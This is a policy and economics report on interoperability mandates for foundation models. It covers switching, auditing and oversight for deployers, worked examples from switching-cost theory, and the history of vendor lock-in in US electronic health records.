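# Interoperability Mandates for Foundation Models: Switching, Auditing and Oversight, with Lessons from Electronic Health Records

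## What deployers need from a model provider, and what an interoperability mandate is

An interoperability mandate is a legal rule that requires a supplier to make its product work with other suppliers' products, or to let customers take their data to a competitor. Governments have imposed such rules on software companies, banks and makers of medical record systems. Some researchers and campaigners now want similar rules for foundation models, which are large AI models trained for general use that other organisations build products on. Examples are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A provider is the company that develops a model or offers it as a service, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own work.

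Advocates hope that such rules would keep the market open and let a deployer switch away from a model that proves unsafe, or have somebody outside the company examine it. These aims call for different rules, largely because a deployer holds little of the model it uses.

### What the provider holds and what the deployer holds

In a hypothetical hospital, doctors write many pages of notes during a patient's stay, but the family doctor needs a one-page summary when the patient goes home. The hospital keeps its notes in an electronic health record (EHR) system with a button that summarises the discharge notes. When a hospital doctor presses it, the system gathers the notes and adds a prompt (written instructions, such as to list every change in medication). It sends both to the model provider's computers through an application programming interface (API), the documented way for one program to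 send requests to another. The provider's computers run the model and return a summary, which the hospital doctor reads, corrects and signs.

When a model is closed-weight, its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, never leave the provider. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, describe most commercial use as closed-weight and cite market research in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together took 88% of spending on model APIs. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the customer controls the prompt, the material sent with it and any checks that its own software runs around the request, but not the weights, the training data, the updates or the provider's own logs.

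The hospital has only partial control even over which model it uses. Some model names are aliases, which the provider moves from one dated version to another. OpenAI moved its alias "chat-latest" to a newer version in October 2026, and advises customers to use other names for production work. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) identifies other things that can change the behaviour a customer sees: routers that send requests to different submodels, safety filters, and rules about which tools the model may use. A careful hospital would request a dated version by name, which removes much of the uncertainty until the provider retires that version.

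The provider also sets the retirement date. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but it may retire previews with about two weeks' notice, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days. Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and retired it on 30 November, after which requests to it fail. Microsoft, which hosts models in its cloud, normally retires a version 18 months after launch and grants no extensions. Under the policy in its *model retirements*, Microsoft automatically moves standard deployments to a replacement, but if a customer has declined automatic upgrades, the service stops. On 31 March 2026 it replaced two versions of GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 this way. In the hospital, a later-generation model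 would have begun writing the summaries, with no change to the button that requests them. Sixty days may be ample for a shopping site but rather short for a hospital that wants clinicians to check several hundred summaries before the switch.

The provider also sets prices and terms of service, and it can refuse a customer. Windsurf, a startup with an AI coding tool, used an Anthropic model by default until Anthropic cut off its access after reports that OpenAI might buy the startup. According to Ramzanali and Rajan, Anthropic's executives said they wanted to avoid helping their chief competitor, but Anthropic also had its own coding tool to protect. A hospital does not compete with AI companies, so it is less likely to lose access for competitive reasons. It could still lose a model because of a government's decision. Schoemaker's *The Off-Switch Problem* describes how foreign users lost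 access to Anthropic's most capable models in 2026 under a United States export-control directive.

If the maker of the record system buys access to the model and builds the summary button, the hospital has no contract with the model's provider. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces how information passes from provider to deployer through an intermediary under the European Union's AI Act, with hiring software as the example. The model's provider must give certain documentation to the company that builds the application, and that company gives the deployer instructions for use. A hospital in this position would learn about the model through the maker of the record system.

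If a model's weights are open, a hospital can download the model and run it on its own machines. Nobody can then replace that copy or switch it off remotely, and the hospital's engineers can inspect the model's internal workings. But the hospital must pay for the computers, find the staff, keep the system secure and take responsibility for safety. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes, the provider's usage policy no longer controls anything once the weights are public, and an outsider can remove a model's safety training in an afternoon. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats openness as a matter of degree, from good documentation of a closed API to downloadable weights. Developers can also change how open they are. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then released Muse Spark in 2026 without publishing its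 weights. A hospital with a Llama model can keep its copy, but has no assurance that a successor will be open.

### Switching, auditing and overseeing

A deployer in the hospital's position wants three abilities, and it helps to define each narrowly.

Switching means moving from one model to another, or to none. This report calls it safety switching when the reason is that the first model is unsafe, withdrawn or no longer trusted. Redirecting requests to a new address is a small part of the work. The hospital has adjusted its prompts to how one model behaves, and its staff have learned where that model tends to go wrong, for instance by dropping a stopped medicine from the list. Xu and colleagues describe such know-how as a source of lock-in, which is dependence on a supplier because leaving is too expensive or difficult. The hospital must rebuild any of this knowledge that doesn't carry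 over to the next model.

An independent audit is an examination of a model, or of its use, by someone the provider neither controls nor employs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, ask that an audit be systematic and based on evidence, and that it establish whether a company's claims are accurate or its practices meet a standard. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, rank the levels of access an auditor can have. At the lowest level, the auditor sees only the model's answers. Next come the scores or probabilities behind each answer, and then the activity of the model's internal layers, starting with the one nearest the output. The hospital itself has the lowest level of access or close to it, so it can hardly give an auditor more. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments rely on public information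 and publicly available products.

Oversight is what the deployer does while the model is in use. The hospital can log each request and answer with the model version, monitor the summaries for errors, and let a doctor override any summary. It can also stop the service and go back to writing summaries by hand. Most of this needs no help from the provider, but the hospital may struggle to find out why something went wrong. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) notes that a company building on someone else's model cannot probe it as it would its own, so its explanations depend on those that others supply. Some of the log may also be unreadable. When a model reasons over several steps, OpenAI can return the intermediate reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer may store and send back but cannot read or translate for a rival's model. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* describes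 similar encryption at Anthropic and Google. Its publisher, Mozilla AI, is building a competing tool and so has a reason to emphasize the problem, but the technical description is specific enough to check.

A deployer can have one of these abilities without the others. Suppose that two providers offer closed models through identical interfaces and the hospital has kept good tests of its own. It can then switch models fairly easily, but it cannot examine the inside of either one. In another case, an auditor with deep access might find that a model invents drug doses in one summary out of a thousand, but the hospital's record system supports only that model, so the only alternative is to go back to handwritten summaries. And a hospital with excellent logs and an off switch may have neither an alternative model nor an auditor's report. Still, each ability is more useful when the deployer also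 has the others. A provider is under little pressure to act on an audit finding if its customers cannot leave, and a deployer that can leave but cannot examine anything has poor grounds for choosing a replacement.

### Four kinds of mandate

*Mandated interoperability in digital markets* (2023), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, defines interoperability as the ability of different products to communicate and work together, and portability as the ability of users to take their data out or have it transferred. It also distinguishes horizontal interoperability, between competing services, from vertical interoperability, between services that complement each other. Two email services need horizontal interoperability because their users write to one another. The hospital needs its record system to work with either Claude or Gemini through the same vertical connection,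 but it doesn't need the two models to exchange messages. Arguments for mandates that rest on connecting the users of rival networks therefore apply only weakly to this case.

The rules that lawmakers have written or that researchers propose fall roughly into four kinds.

The most familiar interoperability mandate is a duty to export the customer's data. The European Union's Data Act, which covers cloud and other data processing services, provides that where no common standard exists, a provider must on request export the customer's exportable data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format. For the hospital, this might mean its stored prompts, logs, corrected summaries and test cases. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for the services where customers had kept reusable prompts and run their evaluations, so a hospital that stored its only tests there would have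 had to move them. The Act exempts digital assets protected by intellectual property rights or trade secrecy, and a provider would presumably place its model's weights in that category. If the hospital has paid to fine-tune a model, that is, to train it further on examples of good summaries, it could take the examples but would have to leave the fine-tuned model behind. Even the data may be of little use elsewhere. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) calls portability without compatible formats or affordable transfer "largely formal".

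Open and documented interfaces go further, since they let the hospital's software connect to a new model without a rebuild. The European Commission set a precedent in 2004 when it required Microsoft to disclose the specifications of its proprietary protocols. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) treats that case as the first in a series that includes British open banking. A common interface would also make it easier to put the hospital's own logging and monitoring tools between the record system and whichever model it uses. Donahoe and Komaitis (2026) stress this use in *Why AI Sovereignty Depends on Interoperability Standards*, and want governments to set expectations for logging and human oversight along with the interfaces. An interface cannot guarantee that the new model writes equally good summaries. *The Substitution Escrow Threshold* (2026) makes the same observation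 about cloud services under the Data Act, which creates a right to switch but leaves the buyer to find out whether a given replacement is adequate.

A ban on obstruction forbids a provider to interfere but may impose no duty to build anything new. The best-known example is the rule against information blocking in American health law. ONC (2024), the federal office that certifies record software, defines information blocking as a practice likely to interfere with access to electronic health information, or with its exchange or use, unless the law requires the practice or an exception covers it. The Data Act takes a similar approach to cloud services. Its Recital 79, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, explains that voluntary codes of conduct had seen limited uptake, and that providers must therefore remove commercial, technical and contractual obstacles to switching. For foundation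 models, the neutrality rule that Ramzanali and Rajan propose would forbid a provider to discriminate unreasonably in price, speed or quality among similar customers, including its own products. That rule would have been relevant to Windsurf's case. A ban could also help auditors if legislators wrote it to cover retaliation against people who test a model in good faith.

Access for outside examiners is the only one of the four that involves looking inside the model. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors secure access to non-public material, including model internals, training processes and interviews with staff. Companies resist this, and their reasons are partly sound. Goyal and colleagues point out that even ordinary API access can let an outsider extract training data or train a cheaper imitation of the model. The hospital would benefit indirectly, by reading the auditor's conclusions,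 and only for a while, because a change to the model can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks.

| Kind of mandate | Switching | Independent audit | Oversight in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export of the customer's data | Helps, if another system can read the data | Little, beyond records of past use | Helps, if the export includes logs |
| Open, documented interfaces | Helps most with the technical connection | Makes outside testing easier, shows nothing of the internals | Helps the deployer attach its own logging and monitoring |
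| Ban on obstructing access | Removes contractual and commercial barriers | Only if it protects testers | Only if it covers logs and version information |
| Access for outside examiners | Informs the choice of model, provides no exit | Serves it directly | Shows what to watch for, until the model changes |

No entry in the table requires a provider to keep a model running. A hospital that wants to keep using its current model for five more years would need a contract that guarantees this, or a copy of the weights.

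### Why health records are the comparison

American hospitals came to depend on record systems that were hard to leave, and the United States responded by banning information blocking and requiring certified systems to be able to export data. This provides evidence on how two of the four kinds of mandate work in practice. The comparison is weakest for a model's behaviour. A record is data that the hospital owns, and if the export works, a penicillin allergy means the same thing in the new system as in the old. The way a model summarises a discharge note comes from the provider's weights acting on the hospital's prompt, so the hospital neither owns it nor can export it. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The future of AI hinges on data portability and APIs* (2025) accepts this limit and argues for common ground at the points where users and businesses connect to a model, while leaving its internal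 workings alone. Riley (2025), in *Governing AI starts with giving users control over their data*, likewise excludes weights and training data from the portability he recommends. Experience with health records should therefore be a fair guide to what happens to the hospital's prompts, logs and test cases under a mandate, but a much poorer guide to whether the next model will behave like the last.

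## What economic models predict about switching costs and mandated compatibility

Economists have studied lock-in since the 1980s, mostly in computing, telephones and banking. They distinguish switching costs, which tie a customer to its own earlier choice, from network effects, which tie it to other customers' choices. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) surveys both. Under its definition, a customer faces a switching cost when it has made an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it for another. The hospital's prompts, test cases and staff training fit this definition well. Some switching costs are real, such as relearning a product, and others are contractual, such as a loyalty rebate that the customer forfeits by leaving. A legal rule can abolish contractual costs, but the hospital would still have to check several hundred summaries from a new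 AI model.

### A two-year example

Farrell and Klemperer's simplest case has two identical sellers and one customer, who needs one unit in each of two periods. Nobody discounts the future, and the sellers cannot commit to later prices. Suppose the customer is a hospital, a year of AI service costs either provider 10 to supply, and changing providers would cost the hospital 4.

In the second year, the rival can offer a price of 10, which just covers its cost. Switching would cost the hospital another 4, so its current provider can charge just under 14 and keep it, for a profit of 4. Both providers know in the first year that whoever signs the hospital will earn this profit, so they bid the first-year price down to 6. The hospital pays 20 over the two years.

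Now suppose a mandate halves the switching cost to 2. The later price falls to 12, but signing the hospital is worth only 2 to a provider, so the first-year price rises to 8 and the total is again 20. More generally, if the cost of supply is c1 in the first year and c2 later, and the switching cost is s, the two prices are c1 − s and c2 + s. Their total is c1 + c2, whatever the value of s.

A mandate could therefore lower the price that locked-in customers pay, as its drafters intended, without changing their total bill. Anyone who measured only second-year prices would overstate the benefit.

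The result is different if the mandate takes effect between the two years. The hospital has already paid 6 and then pays 12, so it saves 2 at the provider's expense. Later customers don't get this saving, because providers will have stopped offering the price of 6. Farrell and Klemperer point out that policy debates often happen after customers are locked in. Incumbents will oppose a mandate at that stage, but their opposition does not prove that switching costs raise prices overall.

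### When the total price does change

The cancellation depends on strong assumptions. The table changes them one at a time, except in the second and third rows, which each combine a short-sighted buyer with one other change. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Case | Switching cost 4 | Switching cost 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 6 + 14 = 20 | 8 + 12 = 20 |
| Short-sighted buyer; one provider's later cost is 9 | 7 + 14 = 21 | 9 + 12 = 21 |
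| Short-sighted buyer; only one provider in the first year | 16 + 14 = 30 | 16 + 12 = 28 |
| First-year price cannot go below 8 | 8 + 14 = 22 | 8 + 12 = 20 |
| Later price fixed at 10, but quality can fall | 9 + 10 + 4 = 23 | 9.5 + 10 + 2 = 21.5 |

Short-sighted buyers, who are often blamed for lock-in, lose nothing in the basic example, because the providers look ahead and their bidding gives even a careless buyer the full discount. Farrell and Klemperer show that buyers' foresight matters once the providers' later costs differ. In the second row, the provider with the later cost of 9 can charge a locked-in hospital 14, whereas its rival could charge only 13. A hospital that looked ahead would demand an extra 1 off the first-year price to compensate. A short-sighted hospital doesn't ask, and pays 21. Halving the switching cost doesn't help it, because it still overpays by 1.

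Market power in the first year does more damage. In the third row, a single provider serves the market that year, and the hospital values each year's service at 16. A short-sighted hospital pays 16 and is then locked in, so the mandate saves it 2. A hospital with foresight would know it could wait a year and buy from competing providers at 10. It would therefore pay no more than 12 in the first year, or 14 under the mandate, and its total would be 26 with or without the mandate.

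The fourth row covers limits on introductory discounts. Very low prices may attract customers who leave as soon as the offer ends, so a provider may stop short of 6. It might also spend its expected profit on salespeople and advertising. The hospital then pays the high later price without having had the early discount.

Falling quality is probably the most relevant case for AI. Suppose the contract fixes the second-year price at 10. The provider can still let the service deteriorate until the hospital's loss approaches 4, the point at which it would leave. If this saves the provider only 1, it can afford a first-year discount of only 1, and the hospital ends up worse off than without a fixed price. Farrell and Klemperer therefore warn that a contract that covers price but not quality can be worse than none. Quality is hard to write into a contract for a hosted AI model, partly because the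 provider can change the model's behaviour without changing the price.

In most of the more elaborate models, switching costs do raise prices. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives two reasons. Firms concentrate on their existing customers and compete less for their rivals' customers. And customers who expect to be locked in care about future prices as well as today's, so a price cut today wins fewer of them. Even where the total price stays the same, low prices followed by high ones distort use. For example, people buy too elaborate a printer and then print too little because the ink is expensive. In a 2006 draft of their survey, Farrell and Klemperer favour "thoughtfully pro-compatibility public policy" and advise regulators to look hardest at incompatibility that a powerful firm has chosen when compatibility would have cost no more.

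### A deployer with an unsafe model

In the basic example nobody switches, because nothing makes switching worthwhile. Suppose instead that the hospital learns in the second year that its AI model sometimes invents drug doses. It expects these errors to cost it 3 in corrections and legal claims, and a rival offers a safe model at the same price. The hospital will switch if switching costs 2, but if it costs 4, the hospital does better to stay and bear the loss.

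The result is the same if the provider can adjust its price. The locked-in hospital was paying 14, and the provider must cut the price to 11 to keep it. The provider does so because 11 is still above the cost of supply. With a switching cost of 2, the provider would have to cut its price from 12 to 9, which is below cost, so it would let the hospital leave. The locked-in hospital gets a discount of 3 for keeping an unsafe model, but its patients get no compensation.

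Patients are the main reason to treat safety separately from price. Suppose the errors also do 5 in harm to patients. The full harm is then 8, twice the switching cost of 4, but the hospital still stays because it counts only its own loss of 3. If a mandate lowers the switching cost to 2, the hospital leaves, and spending 2 prevents a harm of 8. If such a failure has a one-in-ten chance of occurring, the mandate is worth 0.6 per hospital in advance, of which 0.5 goes to patients and only 0.1 to the hospital and its provider. The hospital and its provider therefore have little reason to arrange easy switching themselves. A mandate with no effect on total price could still be worth having, depending on what it costs to run.

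Lower switching costs do not make the hospital account for harm to patients. If its own expected loss were 1, it would keep using the model even at a switching cost of 2, although the full harm would be 6. Legal liability, or a duty to stop using the model, would address this more directly. The hospital also has to know about the problem. If nobody has audited the model, the hospital may estimate its loss at 1 when the true figure is 3, and so keep using it.

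Lower switching costs can also reduce overall welfare. If a rival AI model costs 3 less to supply but does 5 more harm to patients, a hospital facing a switching cost of 4 will keep its safer model, but at a switching cost of 2 it will move to the cheaper one. The safety argument for mandates therefore assumes that deployers will mostly switch to safer models. That seems plausible after a publicised failure, but less so when budgets are tight and nobody has compared the models' safety.

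### Compatibility and network effects

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, ask whether firms will make their products compatible without being forced to. They assume a customer will pay r + v(y) for a product, where r is the customer's own liking for it and v(y) is the value of belonging to a network of expected size y. The network includes every firm's customers if the products are compatible, but only the seller's own customers if they are not. Katz and Shapiro also assume that firms sell otherwise identical goods and choose their output once, and that customers' expectations about network size are correct.

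When products are fully compatible, the only outcome is that the firms share the market equally. Incompatible products may lead to several possible outcomes, including some in which one firm serves everyone simply because everyone expected it to.

A firm's attitude to compatibility depends on its size. Suppose one firm has 80 customers and another has 20, and each customer values a network at 1 for every 20 members. The large network is worth 4 to each customer and the small one is worth 1. Compatibility makes both worth 5. This improves the small firm's product by 4 and the large firm's by only 1, and it removes the large firm's lead. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist compatibility even when society would gain, and that small firms tend to favour it even in some cases where its costs exceed its benefits. A regulator should therefore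 discount small AI companies' support for mandates as well as large companies' objections.

Farrell and Saloner (1985) show in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* that an industry can get stuck with an inferior standard when firms have incomplete information, because each may hesitate to switch without knowing whether the others will follow. Economists call this excess inertia. It cannot occur in their model if all firms have complete information and the same preferences. In theory, firms can also rush to a new standard that isn't worth the move.

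How far this applies to foundation models is debatable. One hospital gains little directly when another uses the same AI model. Computers are a closer parallel, since buyers prefer popular hardware because more software exists for it. Similarly, makers of record systems and monitoring tools may support the most popular provider's interface first. Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that such effects justify intervention at all. They argue that many so-called network externalities either don't reduce welfare or can be resolved through ownership and contracts. Klemperer considers it a minority view that network effects are generally unimportant.

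Compatibility can raise prices. Suppose two firms each sell an AI model and a monitoring tool. The first firm's costs are 4 for the model and 6 for the tool, and the second firm's are the reverse. If each firm's model works only with its own tool, each set costs 10 to supply, and competition drives the price to 10. If customers can mix the parts, each firm only has to undercut its rival's cost of 6 on the part it makes for 4, so the customer pays about 12 for both. Farrell and Klemperer discuss this result and note that it depends on having only two firms. With more sellers of each part, customers often do better under compatibility. A compatibility mandate is therefore less likely to raise prices where several firms already make each part.

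### Whether portability helps new firms enter

A new provider can easily compete for hospitals that have never bought an AI service, because they have nothing to switch from. If established firms must charge old and new customers the same price, they tend to keep it high to profit from the old ones, which lets the newcomer undercut them. Taking customers from an incumbent is much harder, because the newcomer must compensate each of them for the cost of switching. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs make small-scale entry easy, often too easy, and large-scale entry too hard. The difficulty of large-scale entry is the more serious problem for a company that must recover the cost of training a leading AI model, though less so while many customers are still choosing their first provider.

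This also explains how a mandate could backfire. Once customers can leave easily, the incumbent has less to gain from a high price and competes harder for new customers. *The Impact of Data Portability on Platform Competition* reports that policies that lower switching costs may unintentionally hurt entry because the incumbent becomes less accommodating, and that higher switching costs help prevent one firm from taking the whole market. Chen also combines switching costs with network effects, but finds that removing switching costs may substantially reduce the likelihood that the market tips to one firm. The two results rest on different assumptions, and theory alone doesn't show which assumptions better describe AI providers.

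Lam and Liu (2019), in *Does Data Portability Facilitate Entry?*, identify another way portability can protect an incumbent. In their model, an incumbent serves customers alone in the first period, and a newcomer may enter in the second. Customers decide how much data to give the incumbent. If they switch, they can take some or all of that data with them, but not what the incumbent has derived from it, such as personalised recommendations. The right to portability in European data protection law similarly covers data that a person provided but not data that a company inferred.

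For any given amount of data, portability then makes it easier for a customer to leave. But because the data will keep its value after a move, the customer also entrusts more of it to the incumbent at the start. The extra data improves the derived service, which the customer would lose by leaving.

Lam and Liu measure the barrier to entry by how much better the newcomer's basic service has to be than the incumbent's. The incumbent's advantage per unit of data is 1 − λ + v, where λ is the share of the data's value that customers can take with them and v is the value of the derived service. If v is 3 and there is no portability, the advantage is 4 per unit, so the barrier is 4 when customers entrust one unit of data to the incumbent. Full portability reduces the advantage to 3 per unit. The barrier then falls to 3 if customers still entrust one unit, but rises to 4.5 if they respond to portability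 by entrusting one and a half units.

Without a derived service, portability always makes entry easier. It raises the barrier to entry at every step from no portability to full portability only if v exceeds 2, meaning that an extra unit of data adds more value through the derived service than through the basic service over both periods. Entry is more likely to become harder if the derived service draws on all customers' data together, because each customer then ignores the benefit of its data to the others. If customers think only about the first period, portability doesn't lead them to entrust more data, so entry becomes easier. If they look ahead but overlook the derived service, entry is more likely to become harder. Even where entry becomes harder, customers gain in the basic version of the theory because their data is worth more to them, though they could lose in the longer run if better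 firms stay out.

Lam and Liu's model applies only partly to AI. The fine-tuned model that a hospital must leave behind is much like a derived service. But Lam and Liu assume that firms do not compete on price and that the newcomer has no derived service as good as the incumbent's. AI providers charge their business customers, and a rival could fine-tune its own model on the examples that the hospital exports. The perverse effect therefore seems less likely for ordinary API customers than for users of a free service that has learned their habits over several years. As one remedy, Lam and Liu suggest making more kinds of data portable.

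### Investment, and the choices a regulator faces

Mandates may also discourage investment. If rivals can share the benefit of an improvement, its developer earns less from making it. A provider might spend $5 million on research that will bring in $6 million, but not if competitors would get half of that $6 million under a mandate.

The strength of this objection depends on what the provider invested in. In the two-year example, it gave up 4 in the first year to capture the hospital, and a mandate that halves the switching cost takes away part of the return. Farrell and Klemperer think the fear of losing this kind of investment is unlikely to slow progress and may even help. Research that produces a better AI model is different. A duty to export customers' prompts and test cases would leave most of the reward for it intact, but a duty to share weights would remove much of it.

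Cennamo and Meyers (2026), in *Mandating Openness in Regulated Markets*, turn such considerations into a four-step procedure for regulators. Their paper, written for the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), is more about digital platforms and telecommunications than AI. Apple, Google, Qualcomm and the French telecoms regulator Arcep gave the project support or input. Apple and Google are subject to openness duties in Europe, so the paper's emphasis on careful limits deserves some caution, although Cennamo and Meyers also warn that platforms exaggerate security risks to avoid opening up.

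A regulator must first decide whether to intervene. Cennamo and Meyers would require an important and lasting bottleneck, weak competition, and no good reason for the bottleneck's owner to restrict access. For connections between different layers of a market, they add the condition that the owner competes with the firms that need access. AI providers that sell their own coding tools meet this last condition. It is much less clear that any one provider is a lasting bottleneck, and their paper advises caution in young markets where firms are still trying out designs.

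Cennamo and Meyers want regulators to require openness for specific functions instead of whole systems, and they consider opening a product's core riskier than opening its outer interfaces. They cite research on handheld computers from 1990 to 2004, in which giving outside developers access was associated with up to a fivefold acceleration in new devices, compared with roughly 20% for opening the core. Those companies opened up voluntarily, so the figures are weak evidence about the effects of mandates. For foundation models, this reasoning supports requiring openness for export formats, logs and basic request formats rather than weights.

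A regulator that mandates compatibility must decide how much access to require. Under the strictest rule, outsiders use the same interface as the provider's own products, on the same terms. A looser rule requires only that outsiders can achieve the same results. A still looser rule requires access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, which lets the provider charge and screen applicants. The lightest option requires only that the rules about access be transparent and fair. Strict rules give newcomers more certainty, but they can weaken the provider's incentive to invest and cost more to carry out.

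A regulator implementing a mandate can exempt new investments for a time, set a price for access, limit what outsiders may use that access for, and refer disputes to an independent body. Each has a drawback. For example, an exemption can end up favouring the incumbent, and a regulator that sets prices knows less about costs than the company it regulates. Cennamo and Meyers also recommend periodic reviews, announced well ahead so that companies can plan.

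A mandate may also make rival products so alike that customers see no difference between them and choose the largest supplier. Cennamo and Meyers think this matters less where most customers are already locked in, since those customers weren't choosing freely among the differences anyway. A common format for AI requests and logs would leave providers plenty of room to differ in how well their models work.

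### What theory cannot settle

The figures of 4 and 2 in the two-year example are invented, and theory cannot supply the real ones. The example also assumes that a mandate halves the switching cost, but a badly designed one might barely reduce it. Theory also cannot establish how much of their later profits AI providers return to customers through early discounts. Klemperer found little convincing evidence on whether switching costs raise profits in general, beyond a few laboratory experiments suggesting that they do. Studies of number portability, open banking and health records are a better guide than theory to what mandates achieve, as are tests of switching between AI models for the size of switching costs.

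A mandate's effect on safety depends heavily on which part of the switching cost it removes. Suppose that, of the hospital's switching cost of 4, retesting summaries and retraining staff account for 3.5, and moving data and rewriting connections account for 0.5. A perfect export rule would lower the cost only to 3.5, so a hospital that expects to lose 3 by keeping an unsafe AI model would still keep it.

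## How hospitals became dependent on their record-system vendors

Even moving the data was hard for American hospitals, partly because of the order in which the federal government paid for things. In 2008 fewer than one hospital in ten had even a basic EHR system. The next year Congress set out to change this with the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, part of its economic stimulus. Savage, Gaynor and Adler-Milstein (2019), in *Digital Health Data and Information Sharing*, put the subsidies at more than $36 billion. The money went to hospitals and doctors who adopted software that met ONC's certification criteria and then made "meaningful use" of it by carrying out tasks that the Medicare agency specified. A doctor could receive $44,000 for complying fully with the first stage.

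The programme rewarded fast adoption. The Medicare agency published the final rules for the first stage in July 2010 and they took effect in 2011, so buyers and vendors had only months to prepare. Buyers who held out were later reimbursed less, according to *Barriers to Electronic Health Record Adoption*, a review of 27 articles. The programme succeeded in getting software installed. Konnoth and Scheffler, in *Can Electronic Health Records Be Saved?*, report that almost 84% of hospitals had at least a basic system by 2015, and that the share of doctors' offices with one rose from about 17% to nearly 54%.

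Exchange between systems lagged far behind. Savage and her co-authors cite national data showing that only 25% of hospitals in 2014 and 30% in 2015 routinely did all four parts of exchange: finding outside records, sending them, receiving them and integrating them. The share was still below half in 2018, according to *Association of Hospital Interoperable Data Sharing With Alternative Payment Model Participation*. The record of a 2015 Senate HELP Committee hearing, *Achieving the Promise of Health Information Technology*, includes the case of Reid Blackwelder, a family doctor in Tennessee who could see the local hospital from his clinic. The clinic and the hospital had electronic records from different vendors, so when he admitted a patient he printed his notes and sent the hospital a copy.

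The subsidy rules required hospitals and doctors to exchange very little information. Konnoth and Scheffler write that officials left exchange out of the first stage, but Savage and colleagues describe a requirement to have received information from someone else. Some milestones required only one exchange with an outside organisation in twelve months. The second stage required an electronic summary for at least 10% of the patients whom a hospital or doctor passed on to someone else, so the rest could be sent on paper. Many hospitals met the 10% threshold, but few sent electronic summaries for most of their transfers.

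Officials went slowly because most hospitals and doctors had no electronic records in 2009, and the Obama administration worried about requiring them to exchange records they didn't have. Konnoth and Scheffler add that neither Congress nor the administration appreciated how strongly vendors and hospitals would resist. Congress provided $300 million in seed money for regional exchange networks, less than 1% of what it spent on adopting electronic records. Some Medicaid funds were also available.

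### Many vendors at first

Established vendors still faced competition under the subsidies. *HITECH Spurs EHR Vendor Competition and Innovation, Resulting in Increased Adoption* (2014) reports that the number of vendors active on Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions from doctors to pharmacies, rose from 96 in early 2009 to 229 in early 2012. Small practices in particular took up cheaper web-based products.

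Concentration also fell slightly. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the usual measure, went from 1,022 in 2009 to 876 in 2012, well within the range that American competition authorities regard as competitive. The index is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so ten equal firms would score 1,000 and a monopoly 10,000.

Most of the newcomers stayed small, however. The ten largest vendors had 76% of active prescribers in 2009 and 77.5% in 2012. In 2012 they averaged about 31,000 prescribers each, while the other 219 vendors averaged roughly 400. This pattern is close to what Farrell and Klemperer's theory predicts for a market full of first-time buyers, and about three-quarters of the network's active prescribers in 2012 had adopted electronic records after the Act.

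The data cover doctors who prescribe electronically, so they are a poor guide to hospitals, and they end when the first stage of meaningful use begins. The researchers came from Surescripts and two federal agencies, including ONC, which ran the certification programme. More importantly, the number of vendors competing for a first sale is weak evidence of how easily the customer could leave afterwards. In a much more critical retrospective, the think tank CEPR argues that the "rush to adopt" favoured established vendors and let them charge high prices. Both accounts could be right if many firms competed for new customers and a few kept most of them. Later concentration is a separate matter, and mandates were only one possible cause of it.

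### How vendors kept their customers

Much of the detail comes from David Kendrick, a doctor who testified at the Senate hearing in July 2015. He ran MyHealth Access Network, a non-profit exchange in Oklahoma that connected 275 organisations. He was not neutral, because MyHealth depended on getting data out of vendors' systems cheaply, but his account is unusually specific.

Data formats were the first obstacle. Certified systems had to produce a patient summary in a common format, but the standards left vendors much freedom in how they filled it in. Kendrick said that MyHealth had processed millions of these summaries without finding a completely correct one. Many listed medicines and laboratory results without standard codes. A doctor can read an uncoded list, but the receiving software cannot reliably merge it with the patient's other records, so the same drug may appear twice.

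Certification also required vendors to let customers export patient records in bulk, in a standard format, partly so that customers could change vendors. Kendrick said that few vendors offered this as intended. He called it the "Hotel California" problem, after the song about a hotel that guests can never leave. ONC and the certifying body found merit in MyHealth's initial complaints but set no timetable for a remedy. The United States had a limited export mandate before the Cures Act, but it often failed because certifiers tested products in a laboratory and seldom checked them in use. A duty to export prompts and logs from an AI service could fail in the same way.

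Vendors also charged interface fees. Fierce Healthcare's *Data-sharing fees*, citing Politico, reports that doctors paid $5,000 to $50,000 for each connection between their record system and a laboratory, an exchange or a government agency. One group of 250 independent doctors used 30 different record systems, and each vendor wanted between $7,500 and $40,000 for a connection. Even if each vendor charged only once, the group would have paid between $225,000 and $1.2 million. Kendrick thought a fair price was below $2,500 per practice. These figures are mostly for doctors' practices, and hospitals may have paid quite different amounts.

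Some vendors charged for use as well. Kendrick described one whose fee of more than $2 per patient per year added nearly $1 million to the costs of large health systems. HIT Consultant's *Epic to Waive Record Sharing Fees* (2015) reported that Epic, a leading vendor, charged its customers 20 cents for some clinical messages until April 2015, when it dropped the fee and promised not to charge until at least 2020. Epic dropped the fee readily, which suggests that it had not based the fee on the cost of carrying a message, although it may have recovered the money elsewhere. Vendors generally justified their fees by saying that interfaces were complex and took a lot of labour. ONC's *Report on Health Information Blocking* (2015) accepts that costs explain some, but not all, of the variation in fees.

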